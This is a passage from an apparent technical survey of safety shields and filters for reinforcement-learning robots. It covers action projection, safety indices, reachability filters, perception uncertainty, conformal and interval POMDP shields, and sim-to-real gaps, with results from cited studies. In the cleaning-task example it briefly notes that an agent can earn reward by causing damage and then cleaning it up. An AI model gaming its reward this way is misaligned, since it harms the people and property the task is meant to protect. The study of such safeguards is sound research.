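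| Agent proposes (m/s²) | Masking by rescaling | Replacement by full braking | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | −1 | −0.75 |
| 0 | −0.875 | −1 | −0.75 |
| −0.5 | −0.94 | −1 | −0.75 |
| −0.9 | −0.99 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Rescaling maps the agent's full range of actions onto the permitted range, so different proposals still have different effects, but it also changes proposals that were already safe. Projection makes the smallest possible change to the proposal and leaves the robot at the limit of what the filter permits, where the next proposal is likely to need correcting again. Full braking moves the robot further inside that limit.

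In the benchmark by Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, replacement did best on average. All three rules can prevent violations if the check behind them is correct, so the choice between them mostly affects learning and reward. Intervention rates are of little help in making that choice, because a masked agent never has a proposal overruled, however much the mask restricts its actions.

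Projection also causes problems for algorithms that learn from gradients. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* compares making the filter part of the environment, where the agent sees only the consequences, with making it part of the policy, where the algorithm differentiates through the projection. In the second case, changing a proposal from 1 to 0.9 m/s² leaves the executed acceleration at −0.75 m/s², so the gradient is zero and the agent can't use it to improve its proposal. The experiments confirmed that this aliasing of different proposals to the same action does more damage when the filter is part of the policy. With remedies such as a penalty for unsafe proposals, filters in the policy matched or beat those in the environment on a range of tasks.

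Projection becomes harder still when the permitted actions form separate regions, such as one for passing an obstacle on the left and one for passing it on the right. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) reprints a method by Kochdumper and colleagues for such cases. The method calculates the reachable set, which contains every state the vehicle might be in at a given time, as a function of the commands. The solver can then choose the command closest to the agent's proposal from those that keep the whole set clear of obstacles. To save time, the method can approximate the curved sets with simpler shapes, which rules out some safe commands but never admits an unsafe one.

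The team fitted the disturbances in its model to recordings of a small real race car with a top speed of 0.5 m/s. Solving the problem on the car's own processor took 0.14 s on average, in which time the car travels at most 7 cm. A policy trained on four similar courses crashed into an obstacle on a new course, but with the shield it drove around the obstacle and reached the goal.

In a larger test on 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, a trained agent without the shield collided with other road users in ten. The shield prevented all ten collisions, and the agent reached its goal slightly more often with it. Since the agent was already safe in 99.5% of the scenarios, the result shows mainly that the shield did not hinder the agent. The guarantee also depends on other drivers obeying the traffic rules, because the shield predicts only lawful movements.

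### A safety index that needs only a simulator

Barrier functions usually require written equations of motion. Zhao and colleagues replaced these with a simulator that the safeguard can query but not inspect. Their safety index has the opposite sign to h, so low values are safe. For a robot at distance d from an obstacle it is

φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − k(dd/dt)

where d_min is the closest permitted distance, σ is a margin and dd/dt is the rate at which the distance changes. The last term raises the index when the robot is approaching.

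A design rule links k and n to the robot's top speed and strongest braking so that, from every state, some command will stop the index from rising. Researchers on shields call a related property realisability, meaning that the shield always has a safe action to offer. For the corridor robot with a top speed of 2 m/s, n = 1 and no margins, the rule requires k ≥ 2 s. With k = 2 s, the index is safe when d ≥ 2v, like the two-second rule for drivers. The design rule is simple but conservative, since at 2 m/s the robot must stay 4 m from the wall, twice its stopping distance.

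At run time, the safeguard simulates the agent's command for one step. If the index would exceed its limit, the safeguard searches in several directions around that command. It doubles the size of the change until it finds a permitted command, then locates the boundary more precisely by bisection. Of the permitted commands it found, it uses the one closest to the agent's original command.

Zhao and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym with a robot that had to reach a goal, or push a box to it, among hazards or pillars. Over five training runs per task, the protected agent had no violations, even during training. Two methods that constrain expected cost had violations even when their cost limit was set to zero. The protected agent earned 95% of the reward of the competing safe-learning methods, with a spread of nine points. It also had no violations on a four-legged robot with twelve motor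 commands.

The experiments support the design rule. In one randomly chosen unsafe state, an index based on distance alone permitted no commands. A larger k permitted more commands but made the agent more cautious and lowered its reward, so the best k is the smallest that always leaves a command available. Searching in ten directions instead of three raised the reward by about a third but took more than three times as long. The simulator accounted for 98% of the computing time.

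The proof assumes deterministic motion, vanishingly short time steps and at most one obstacle close enough to matter at a time. Two pillars on either side of a narrow gap break the last assumption, since moving away from one means moving towards the other. The safeguard also had an accurate simulator of the robot's world from the start, so the absence of violations shows what a good index can do with perfect predictions, but not how a robot could obtain them.

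### Reachable sets from recorded data

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (2022), Selim, Alanwar and colleagues built a filter called BRSL that needs neither equations nor a simulator. Before training, they gave each robot random commands in an empty space and recorded 500 time steps, or 50 seconds at ten steps per second.

BRSL checks a plan in four steps:

1. The agent predicts its next few actions with a neural model of the environment.
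2. For each step, the filter fits a linear approximation to the recorded data and calculates a set that should contain every possible state. It enlarges the set to allow for noise and for how much the robot's response might vary between recorded points.
3. If the set touches an obstacle, the filter shifts the actions in the direction that moves it away.
4. The new plan must end with the robot at rest. If the filter finds no such plan in time, the robot continues with the last safe one.

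BRSL is a predictive filter that uses reachable sets in place of single predicted states. It uses the neural model only to generate candidate plans, so the model's errors can lower reward but not safety. The table compares BRSL with other methods on three simulated robots: a wheeled Turtlebot, a quadrotor and a six-rotor drone in wind.

| Method | Collisions: Turtlebot | Collisions: quadrotor | Collisions: drone in wind | Quadrotor reaches goal | Quadrotor computing time |
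|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRSL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 76% | 60 ms |
| Reachability with a fixed family of plans | 0% | 0% | 2% | 66% | 261 ms |
| Intervention based on a learned advantage | 7.3% | 9.2% | 14% | 61% | 45 ms |
| Linear safety layer | 0% | 0% | 7% | 59% | 40 ms |
| No protection | 48% | 59% | 63% | 54% | 21 ms |

BRSL was the only method without collisions on all three robots. On average, it was fast enough for ten decisions per second, unlike the method with a fixed family of plans. In the wind, BRSL averaged 72 ms per decision with a standard deviation of 35 ms, so it probably sometimes missed the 100 ms deadline and had to fall back on an old plan.

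The Turtlebot never crashed, but it reached its goal in only 57% of episodes, so it must have run out of time in the rest. The goal and collision rates for the unprotected quadrotor add up to 113%, so they can't come from the same set of episodes, and subtracting one from the other would be misleading.

The proof requires an upper bound on how quickly the robot's response can change, the same kind of assumption SafeMDP makes about the ground. Selim and colleagues estimate this bound from the recordings. If the random commands never made the wheels slip, the data don't show that they can. The team found 500 steps sufficient in practice, but left for later work the question of how much data the guarantee needs. BRSL also assumes the obstacles stand still and the robot sees them perfectly.

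### Choosing among safe actions

The filters in both BRSL and the safety index search for a safe action close to the one the agent proposed, but that action may not help the agent reach its goal. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2025, tests how much better a shield performs if it accounts for future reward. The shield updates a copy of the agent's Q-values for nearby states to compare actions in its simulation, and leaves the original unchanged.

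The agent trained on a small grid and then had to cross an altered one without further training. In the first test, new obstacles blocked its usual route. Without a shield, it collided with them. A shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop" kept it safe but left it permanently stuck in front of the obstacle. With the local update but no look-ahead beyond the current move, the agent wandered in a loop. Looking one step further ahead let it find a way around. Its path was on average 6% longer than the shortest one across six starting cells, mostly because the shield included some random moves to escape loops.

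In the second test, a gate on the usual route stayed closed until the third time step. The simple shield waited at the gate, which happened to be the right decision, so it found the shortest path. The predictive shield's path was 6% longer, and an agent retrained on the new grid took a path 35% longer. If the gate had stayed closed until step seven or later, a detour would have been better, but the simple shield would still have waited.

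These grids have at most 49 cells, and the shield with one step of look-ahead took about a second per move. The proof of optimality covers only static obstacles. If an obstacle can move one cell per step in any direction, including diagonally, it could be in any of 25 cells after two steps. A shield that has to avoid all of them would leave the agent about half of a 49-cell grid.

### Results that cannot be compared

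No study described here runs a discrete shield, a learned critic and a barrier function on the same task with the same prior knowledge, so the published figures can't be used to compare the three methods.

The clearest case is Safety Gym, where Zhao and colleagues report zero violations, while Goodall and Belardinelli's shields allowed more than 9,000 in the easiest task they tried. Zhao and colleagues' safeguard could query an accurate simulator and was given the obstacles to avoid, whereas the shields had to learn to predict danger from the agent's own accidents. The gap in violations measures the value of that information and is weak evidence about whether a safety index is better than look-ahead.

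The linear safety layer in the table above, which predicts how a cost changes with the agent's action, performed very differently in two studies. In Selim and colleagues' tests, it prevented every collision on the Turtlebot and the quadrotor. Zhao and colleagues found that it failed to reduce violations in Safety Gym, which they attribute to strongly nonlinear motion. Each team implemented the layer as a baseline for its own method, and the two teams used different robots.

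The methods also guarantee different things. The guarantee of no collisions assumes deterministic motion in Zhao and colleagues' work, bounded noise in BRSL, and law-abiding drivers in the traffic tests. *ProSh* bounds expected cost, but error in its learned critic can let that cost exceed the bound by γΔ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's error and γ is the discount factor for cost. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 loosens the bound by 0.99, which could mean about one extra collision per episode.

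Computing times are hard to compare between methods because they also depend on the processor and the software. Rewards are hard to compare too, because an unprotected agent can collect reward on routes that a safe agent must not take. The three rules for replacing actions are easier to compare because Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues tested them on the same tasks.

The table below therefore compares what the methods require and how they fail, without ranking their results.

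| Method | Required knowledge | Guarantee | Type of action | Run-time cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete shield | Finite model, with probabilities if it allows some risk | Absolute or probabilistic, if the model is right | Discrete | Table lookup | Event missing from the model; too many states |
| Look-ahead | Simulator that can start from the current state | Up to the horizon, or indefinite if each path ends in a safe set | Discrete, or sampled continuous | From one simulated path to a very large search | Harm beyond the horizon; simulator error |
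| Learned critic | Examples of harm | None without a bound on the critic's error | Both | One network pass per action | Unfamiliar states and actions |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Equations of motion and limits on disturbances | Absolute for the model, apart from grid error | Both | Lookup, after a long calculation in advance | Too many dimensions |
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion and a valid h | Absolute for the model while the condition holds | Continuous | Small optimisation problem | Invalid h that leaves no permitted action |
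| Predictive filter | Model, terminal set and a first safe plan | Absolute for the modelled disturbances | Mostly continuous | Optimisation over N steps | Refusal of safe actions when N is short |
| ATACOM | Differentiable constraints and a model of the robot's motion | Constraints hold, apart from tracking and time-step errors | Continuous | Matrix algebra | Constraints that ignore motor limits |

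## Shielding when sensors misread the state

A shield can have the correct label for every state and still let a robot crash, because it uses the label of the state that the sensors report. If the robot is in a different state, that label may be wrong for the robot's actual state.

Suppose the corridor robot's distance reading can be wrong by up to 0.3 m and its speed reading by up to 0.1 m/s. At readings of 2.5 m and 2 m/s, the robot may really be 2.2 m from the wall and moving at 2.1 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 2.1²/2 = 2.205 m, so the robot could hit the wall, even though braking from the measured 2 m/s would take only 2 m and leave half a metre to spare. To be sure of stopping at this speed reading, the robot needs a measured distance of at least 2.205 + 0.3 = 2.505 m.

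If the robot brakes immediately, it touches the wall at only 0.1 m/s. But a shield that treats the readings as correct and checks only the next state would let the robot accelerate at 1 m/s² for one more step, as in the previous section. Even if it then braked fully, it would hit the wall at about 0.9 m/s.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) simulates errors that always place the estimated state deeper inside the safe set than the true state, and shows that an ordinary barrier function then lets the system leave the set. Errors in the other direction only make a robot brake too early.

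### A margin for bounded errors

If engineers know how large a sensor's error can be, they can account for it in the safety rule. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) does this for agents that learn from images. In its method, VSRL, the agent learns its task from the whole image, while a separate object detector uses the same image to locate the objects that matter for safety. The researchers trained the detector beforehand on artificial images made by pasting one picture of each object onto a background in different places and orientations.

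They assume that every detected position is within a known distance of the true one. For a robot driving towards a fixed obstacle, the shield accepts an acceleration a if

2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)

where d is the measured distance, ε is the largest possible error in that distance, v is the speed, B is the strongest braking and T is the longest time until the next decision. Dividing the right-hand side by 2B gives the distance the robot covers before its next decision plus the distance it then needs to stop. A theorem prover called KeYmaera X can check that a robot which always follows such a rule never hits the obstacle.

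With ε = 0.3 m, the corridor robot may hold a speed of 2 m/s only if the measured distance is more than 2.5 m, compared with 2.2 m with a perfect sensor. This rule treats the speed as exact. Allowing for the speed error of 0.1 m/s as well raises the minimum distance to 2.715 m.

Hunt and colleagues compared PPO with and without the shield on four simulated tasks. The table gives medians over at least four runs.

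| Task | Unsafe actions without shield | Unsafe actions with shield | Final reward without shield | Final reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting crosses, avoiding circles | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Following another car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Cleaning up messes among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

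In the cleaning task, hitting an obstacle removes it and creates new messes, so an agent can earn reward by causing damage and then cleaning up. The shield prevents this without changing the reward.

Detection was easy because the images were simple and the detector had trained on pictures of the same objects. The results show that the rule works when the error stays within its bound, but they are little help in finding such a bound for a camera in a real building. Hunt and colleagues suggest testing the detector against images designed to fool it.

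*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) added a margin to the barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −αh so that it holds for every state the robot might be in, given an uncertain reading. At readings of 3 m and 2 m/s and with α = 1, the ordinary condition requires the corridor robot to brake at 0.5 m/s² or more. The worst state that fits these readings, 2.7 m and 2.1 m/s, requires at least 0.76 m/s².

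Checking every possible state can be difficult for more complicated machines, so the team replaced this check with a single condition at the estimated state:

dh/dt − ε(L₁ + L₂‖u‖) ≥ −αh

Here ε bounds the error of the estimate, u is the command, and L₁ and L₂ limit how fast the terms of the ordinary condition can change between neighbouring states. The margin grows with the size of the command because the command's effect depends on the true state. For example, when the corridor robot brakes at a rate b, the change in h includes v times b, so a speed error of 0.1 m/s makes the effect of braking on h uncertain by 0.1b.

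The simpler check is also more conservative. For the corridor robot at 3 m, it requires braking at about 1.2 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver, although 0.76 m/s² would be enough. Engineers can also use the condition in reverse to work out how accurate the estimate must be in each state, and therefore where a camera model needs more training images.

Dean and colleagues tested the robust filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. A model trained on 800 images estimated its position and pitch from a virtual camera. The Segway left its safe set with a standard filter but stayed inside with the robust one, though the comparison shows only one run per filter. The researchers had set the error bound ε to 0.2, but the largest error in the robust run was 0.201, so the proof did not strictly cover it. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021)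 then reported the first test on a real Segway using camera data.

The proof also assumes that each measurement fits exactly one true state, which the model estimates with a small error. But many sensors give the same reading in states that are far apart. For example, two corridors can look the same to a camera even if only one ends in a staircase.

### Actions that are safe in every possible state

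A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state. Several states may produce the same observation, so the agent has to combine its observations with its past actions to form a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) presents a shield that ignores probabilities and tracks only the set of states that are still possible. After each action, a program lists every state the action could have led to from the previous set, then removes those that could not have produced the new observation.

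When the sensors leave several states possible, the shield needs a single action that is safe in all of them. Suppose a robot is driving towards a pillar and cannot tell whether it is slightly to the left or right of the pillar's centre. It must steer left in the first case and right in the second, so no action is safe in both. The shield has to keep the robot out of this situation, for example by making it slow down earlier. It therefore applies the safety game's backward calculation to sets of possible states, and allows an action only if every set the action can lead to still has a safe way to continue.

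This calculation does not need exact probabilities. To rule out harm, the model must include every transition that can happen, but it may also include some that never do. If the shield should also keep the agent out of states from which it can't reach its goal, the model must contain exactly the possible transitions. In both cases, the model must also be right about which observations each state can produce.

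Carr and colleagues trained agents on six small grid worlds for 5,000 episodes each with the REINFORCE algorithm. In two of the versions they tested, they removed the shield after an initial training phase, either suddenly or by applying it less and less often. The table gives the number of episodes with a violation, averaged over the six tasks.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
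|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the proof because the simulated worlds matched the model behind the shield. The gradual removal of the shield is more informative, since an agent that occasionally experienced the result of an unsafe action learned to do without the shield much better than one that lost it all at once. However, 27 accidents would still be too many for most physical robots.

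The shield also made learning faster in several tasks. In a world with hidden obstacles, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield, but reached the goal after about 47 steps with it. In a task where the agent had to evade another robot, the shield made little difference because the collisions it prevented were already unlikely. That agent could also scan its surroundings. At one point the shield blocked two of its moves, and the agent scanned instead, which narrowed down where the other robot could be.

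Giving the agent the set of possible states as an extra input also helped it learn without a shield, but it still took unsafe actions because an untrained agent doesn't know which actions are dangerous in those states.

Fifty states have about 10¹⁵ possible subsets, although an agent may only ever encounter a few of them. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) keeps the calculation manageable by combining smaller shields that limit the size of the sets.

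A more basic problem is that a state with a probability of 49% counts the same as one with a probability of 0.01%. If a camera can mistake any position for any other, however rarely, observations never rule out any position. The set of possible states then keeps growing until no action is safe in all of them.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a smaller set by leaving out unlikely states, while limiting how often it leaves out the true one. A common version works as follows for a classifier that assigns a probability to each state:

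1. Collect calibration images with known states that the classifier did not see in training.
2. Give each image a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the true state.
3. Sort the scores. For 95% coverage with 99 images, use the 95th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new image, include every state whose score would be at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.8, the set includes every state with a probability of at least 20%. When the classifier gives the corridor robot a 70% chance of being far from the wall, 25% of being near it and 5% of being very near, the set contains "far" and "near". The robot may then take only actions that are safe in both states.

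The guarantee requires the new image and the calibration images to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 images is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the threshold. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, though the prediction sets will be larger.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, applied this to an aircraft following the centreline of a taxiway. In a simulator, a small wheeled robot with a camera stood in for the aircraft. They took 5,500 images, 15% of them for calibration, and divided the robot's position and heading into 15 states. At each step, the robot could go straight, left or right. For each state, they first calculated which actions would be acceptable if the robot knew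 its state exactly. The conformal shield then allowed only actions that were acceptable in every state of the predicted set, and the robot was stuck if there were none.

Scarbro and colleagues then calculated how often the robot would fail, get stuck or succeed on journeys of up to 30 steps. At 95% coverage, it rarely got stuck and succeeded more often than a robot whose shield used the classifier's top prediction. At 99% and 99.5%, it failed less often, but it got stuck so often that it succeeded less often than the robot with the simpler shield. They suggest that a stuck robot could take another image, stop or call a human operator. This is reasonable on a taxiway, but an aircraft in the air cannot stop and wait for better information.

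### One reading or a whole journey

Coverage of 99% applies to a single observation. If the errors at different steps are independent, the chance that the set contains the true state at all 100 steps of a journey is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. When the set misses the true state, the shield can't ensure that the chosen action is safe, though it may happen to be.

To contain the true state at all 100 steps with 99% probability, the set would need about 99.99% coverage at each step, which requires at least 9,999 calibration images with the method above. With the 825 images in the taxiway study, the method could guarantee at most about 99.9% coverage without including every state in the set. Errors may also come in runs, for example while the sun shines into the lens. If errors at different steps are not independent, 99% coverage per step guarantees nothing about a 100-step journey, because the 1%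 risks could add up to 100%.

Coverage is also an average over all states. If the aircraft is near the edge of the taxiway in 1% of the images, a classifier could miss the true state in all of those images and still reach 99% coverage.

Scarbro and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for a whole journey only for an agent that always knows its state, not for one with an imperfect camera. If the agent starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, the probability of harm within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, where λ is the risk that the shield allows for each action. With λ = 10%, the strictest setting in their study, the bound for 30 steps is about 96%, which is nearly useless.

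### Beliefs with uncertain error rates

A shield that tracks probabilities can combine evidence from several readings, but to do so it needs the sensor's error rates, which engineers can only estimate from data. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) therefore gives each error rate a range. It assumes that the transition probabilities are known exactly and uses labelled images to estimate Z(o | s), the probability that the classifier reports o when the true state is s. The ranges are Clopper–Pearson intervals, which the robust shields described earlier also use for transition probabilities.

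If the error rates were known, the agent could update its belief b after action a and observation o with Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N

The sum over the old states s predicts where the action leads, Z(o | s′) weights each new state by how likely it is to produce the observation, and N makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the rates are given as ranges instead of exact values, many beliefs fit the same history. The exact set of these beliefs quickly becomes too complicated to calculate, so the shield stores a lowest and a highest probability for each state. This envelope contains every belief that fits the history, along with some that do not.

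The shield allows an action if every belief in the envelope assigns a total probability of at least a threshold β to the states where the action is safe.

The paper illustrates this with two states. The agent has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 of being in state 1, and its action does not change the state. It then receives an observation that state 1 produces with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 and state 2 with a probability of 0.2 to 0.4. The new probability of state 1 is lowest if every uncertain number takes its least favourable value:

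0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538

It is highest if they all take their most favourable values:

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.871

The observation moves the probability range for state 1 from 0.4–0.6 to 0.538–0.871. If an action is safe only in state 1, an envelope shield with β = 0.6 refuses it because the lower limit, 0.538, is below 0.6. A shield that used the midpoint of each input range would calculate a probability of 0.727 and accept the action. A shield that required safety in every possible state would refuse it however often the agent made the same observation, because state 2 always remains possible. If the agent can safely wait for a second identical observation, the lower limit rises to 0.671 and the envelope shield accepts the action.

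### Four case studies

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields on four simulated systems:

- TaxiNet is an aircraft taxiing task with 16 states and 16 possible observations. Its error rates come from a real vision system.
- Obstacle is a grid world with 50 states but only three observations.
- CartPole involves balancing a pole on a cart and has 82 states and 82 observations.
- Refuel is a grid world with 344 states and 29 observations, in which the agent cannot directly see whether it is about to crash or run out of fuel.

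The simplest shield uses only the current observation. The single-belief shield uses Bayes' rule with one estimate for each error rate, and the envelope shield uses a range for each. A sampling shield replaces the envelope with 500 beliefs that fit the ranges, which is faster but may miss the worst case. The shield by Carr and colleagues considers only which states are possible.

Each cell in the table gives the percentages of runs that failed, got stuck, and finished safely, in that order. Each cell covers 200 runs, with error rates drawn at random from the ranges. For each shield with a threshold, the table uses the β that led to the fewest failures.

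| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel | Time per decision in TaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 | Microseconds |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 84 / 16 | 9.4 µs |
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | Too slow | Too slow | 83.1 ms |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 21.2 ms |
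| Possible states | 9 / 91 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | Too many sets | Microseconds |

In CartPole, one observation almost reveals the state, so all the shields that could run did equally well. In TaxiNet, the shield based on possible states found no set of states from which it could guarantee safety and blocked nearly every run from the start. The three shields that track probabilities let about half the runs finish.

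The envelope's advantage over a single belief is clearest in Obstacle, where it reduced failures from 16% to 5.5%, but largely by stopping the agent. Among the runs that didn't get stuck, 28% failed with the envelope and 34% with a single belief. In TaxiNet, the envelope's failure rate was ten points lower, but this may partly be chance, because its failure rate rose from 25.5% to 34% when its threshold went from 0.90 to 0.95, a change that should have made it safer. In a further TaxiNet experiment, with error rates chosen to cause as many failures as possible, the lowest failure rates were 27% for the envelope and 29.5% for a single belief. The envelope left the agent stuck in 19.5% of those runs and the single belief in only 0.5%.

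The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of shield. In Refuel, with the shield that used only the current observation and a threshold of β = 0.5, 97% of runs finished, 3% failed, and none got stuck. At β = 0.9, no runs failed, but 97.5% got stuck.

Computation time limits the more careful methods. The corridor robot makes a decision every 100 ms, which leaves little margin for an envelope that takes 83 ms on average with only 16 states. The sampling shield needed 384 ms per decision in Refuel.

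Scarbro and Mangal also tested the 2025 conformal shield on TaxiNet's original simulated images. At 99.5% coverage, 12.5% of runs failed and 85.5% got stuck. At 95% coverage, none got stuck but 75% failed. On the same images, 32% of runs with the envelope shield failed and 46% got stuck. The conformal shield treats each image separately, so it can't use earlier images to rule out candidate states.

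If the true error rates lie within their ranges, the interval method guarantees that the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ, where γ is the lowest probability that an action the basic shield allows keeps the system in the safe set. In all four case studies, γ is 1. For a 20-step TaxiNet run with β = 0.95, the guaranteed probability is only 36%, while 66% of the runs in the experiment avoided failure. To guarantee 99%, β would have to be about 0.9995, and the agent would probably get stuck most of the time.

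### When the policy or the sensor changes

A learning agent keeps changing its policy, so a guarantee that holds for only one policy is of little use during exploration. Conformal prediction has this weakness because a new policy takes the agent to different states. Suppose the predicted set contains the true state 99.9% of the time near the centreline of a taxiway and 90% of the time near its edge. If 91% of the calibration images come from near the centreline, overall coverage is 99%. If a new policy spends half its time near the edge, coverage with the same camera falls to 95%.

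Scarbro and colleagues propose collecting new calibration images with the shielded agent and repeating the process, but leave open whether this would establish the guarantee. Later papers limit or correct for the effect of each policy change. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts with a policy known to be safe and limits how much more likely a new policy may make any outcome. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an offset to the old threshold to cover the largest effect the new policy could have on the scores, which requires a known bound on this effect. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses the case where other road users react to the robot, so a new policy also changes their behaviour.

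The interval method avoids the problem by estimating error rates separately for each state. A policy that visits the edge more often doesn't change the camera's error rate there. This holds only if the states are fine enough. TaxiNet divides the aircraft's sideways position into five bands, and if the camera makes more mistakes at one side of a band, a policy that keeps to that side will raise the error rate for the whole band.

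Carr and colleagues' shield also remains valid when the policy changes, because its model covers every state the agent could visit. An error margin remains valid if its bound holds in every state the new policy reaches. For example, a bound that engineers have checked only in well-lit corridors may fail when the robot explores a dark one.

Changes in the sensor itself are harder to deal with. If dirt on the corridor robot's sensor raises the largest distance error from 0.3 m to 0.4 m, a robot with a reading of 2.505 m may hit the wall at 0.45 m/s even with full braking. The conformal guarantee no longer applies once the camera's errors differ from those in the calibration images. The shield based on possible states doesn't use error rates, so changes in them don't affect it. But it fails if the sensor makes an error that is impossible under the model, because the program then removes the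 true state from the set and the shield no longer takes it into account.

The interval method tolerates changes in the sensor's error rates that stay within the ranges. If the camera misreads 5 of 100 images of a state, the 95% range for that error rate is about 1.6% to 11.3%, so a rise to 10% in light rain would still be covered. But the ranges only reflect how much data the engineers had. With 500 errors in 10,000 images, the range shrinks to roughly 4.6% to 5.4%, and the same rise would break the guarantee. More data make the shield less conservative but leave less room for the sensor to get worse.

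Repeated errors can make a belief wrong even if the average error rate is correct. Bayes' rule treats every observation as new evidence about the state, but a robot standing still in front of a confusing shadow may make the same mistake in every image. If the agent in the two-state example is in state 2 and receives the misleading observation ten times in a row, the envelope's lower limit for state 1 rises above 99%, and the shield accepts the unsafe action.

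## From simulation to physical robots with cameras

A shield that never fails in a simulator can still fail on a robot. The corridor robot's tyres may grip the real floor less than the simulator assumes, so the robot needs more room to stop. The real corridor may contain a glass door that the simulator lacks. The brakes may also respond late. If the shield triggers full braking 2.1 m from the wall and the brakes take effect 0.15 s later, the robot covers another 0.3 m at full speed and hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s. Finally, the camera may not show something that safety depends on, such as whether the floor is wet.

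More training in the same simulator corrects none of these errors. Engineers can measure a constant delay and make the shield act earlier by that amount, but the other three errors are harder to correct.

### Dynamics that differ from the simulator's

Engineers often know the form of a robot's equations of motion but not every number in them. For example, a robot arm may have to lift a box of unknown weight. In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Shih, Meier and Rai start with a range of plausible values and narrow it while the robot moves.

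They first train a backup policy in simulation that takes the uncertain number p as an additional input. During operation, the framework repeats three steps:

1. Simulate the backup policy from the current state for every value of p in the range, and find the smallest distance from harm in any of these simulations.
2. If this distance is at least a chosen margin, let the robot take any action. Otherwise, apply the backup policy.
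3. Compare the robot's actual movement with the model and update the range.

For the corridor robot, p could be the braking rate. If the rate may be anywhere from 0.5 to 1 m/s², the robot must allow 4 m to stop from 2 m/s. If a few gentle stops narrow the range to 0.8–0.9 m/s², 2.5 m is enough. The robot has to brake to narrow the range, because driving at a steady speed gives no information about its brakes.

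Shih and colleagues prove that the framework never overestimates the true safety margin within the simulated horizon if p has a finite number of possible values and the true value is still in the range. The proof doesn't cover their experiments because p was continuous and the framework checked only a sample of its values.

Each system went through 200 simulated trials, all starting in difficult states close to danger. A robot took random actions whenever the filter allowed them, and a trial failed if the robot hit an obstacle. The table compares the framework with a filter that kept using an incorrect initial mass.

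| System | Trials without a collision, fixed mass | Trials without a collision, updated range |
|---|---|---|
| Two-link arm | 85% | 99.5% |
| Three-link arm | 27.5% | 39.5% |
| Three-link arm with damping | 64.5% | 87% |
| Quadrotor | 85% | 95% |

From random starting states, both filters avoided collisions in more than 90% of trials, and neither was consistently better. Even with the updates, the three-link arm hit the obstacle in about 60% of difficult trials. Results were better with damping, which slows the joints, and Shih and colleagues say this is because a good backup policy was easier to learn. A more accurate estimate of the mass doesn't help much if the backup policy is poor.

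The updates can also prevent false refusals. In an example with a simulated car, a filter that kept its cautious initial range avoided the obstacle but made the car miss its goal, while a filter with updates let the car reach the goal. The framework can also protect an agent while it learns, which the team tried on a simulated two-link arm. They used no physical robot, but altered parameters and added noise to imitate the differences between simulation and reality.

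### Features the simulator leaves out

A range of values cannot help if the model has no variable for the cause of the danger. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car whose simulator contains no ambulances. The trained agent can't tell an ambulance from a large white car, so it drives on when it should pull over. Retraining cannot fix this, because the two situations look the same to the agent but require different actions.

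"Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning" defines an observation as a blind spot if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one real state that produces this observation. Its method trains a model on a person's feedback to predict blind spots, so that the agent can ask for help when it meets one.

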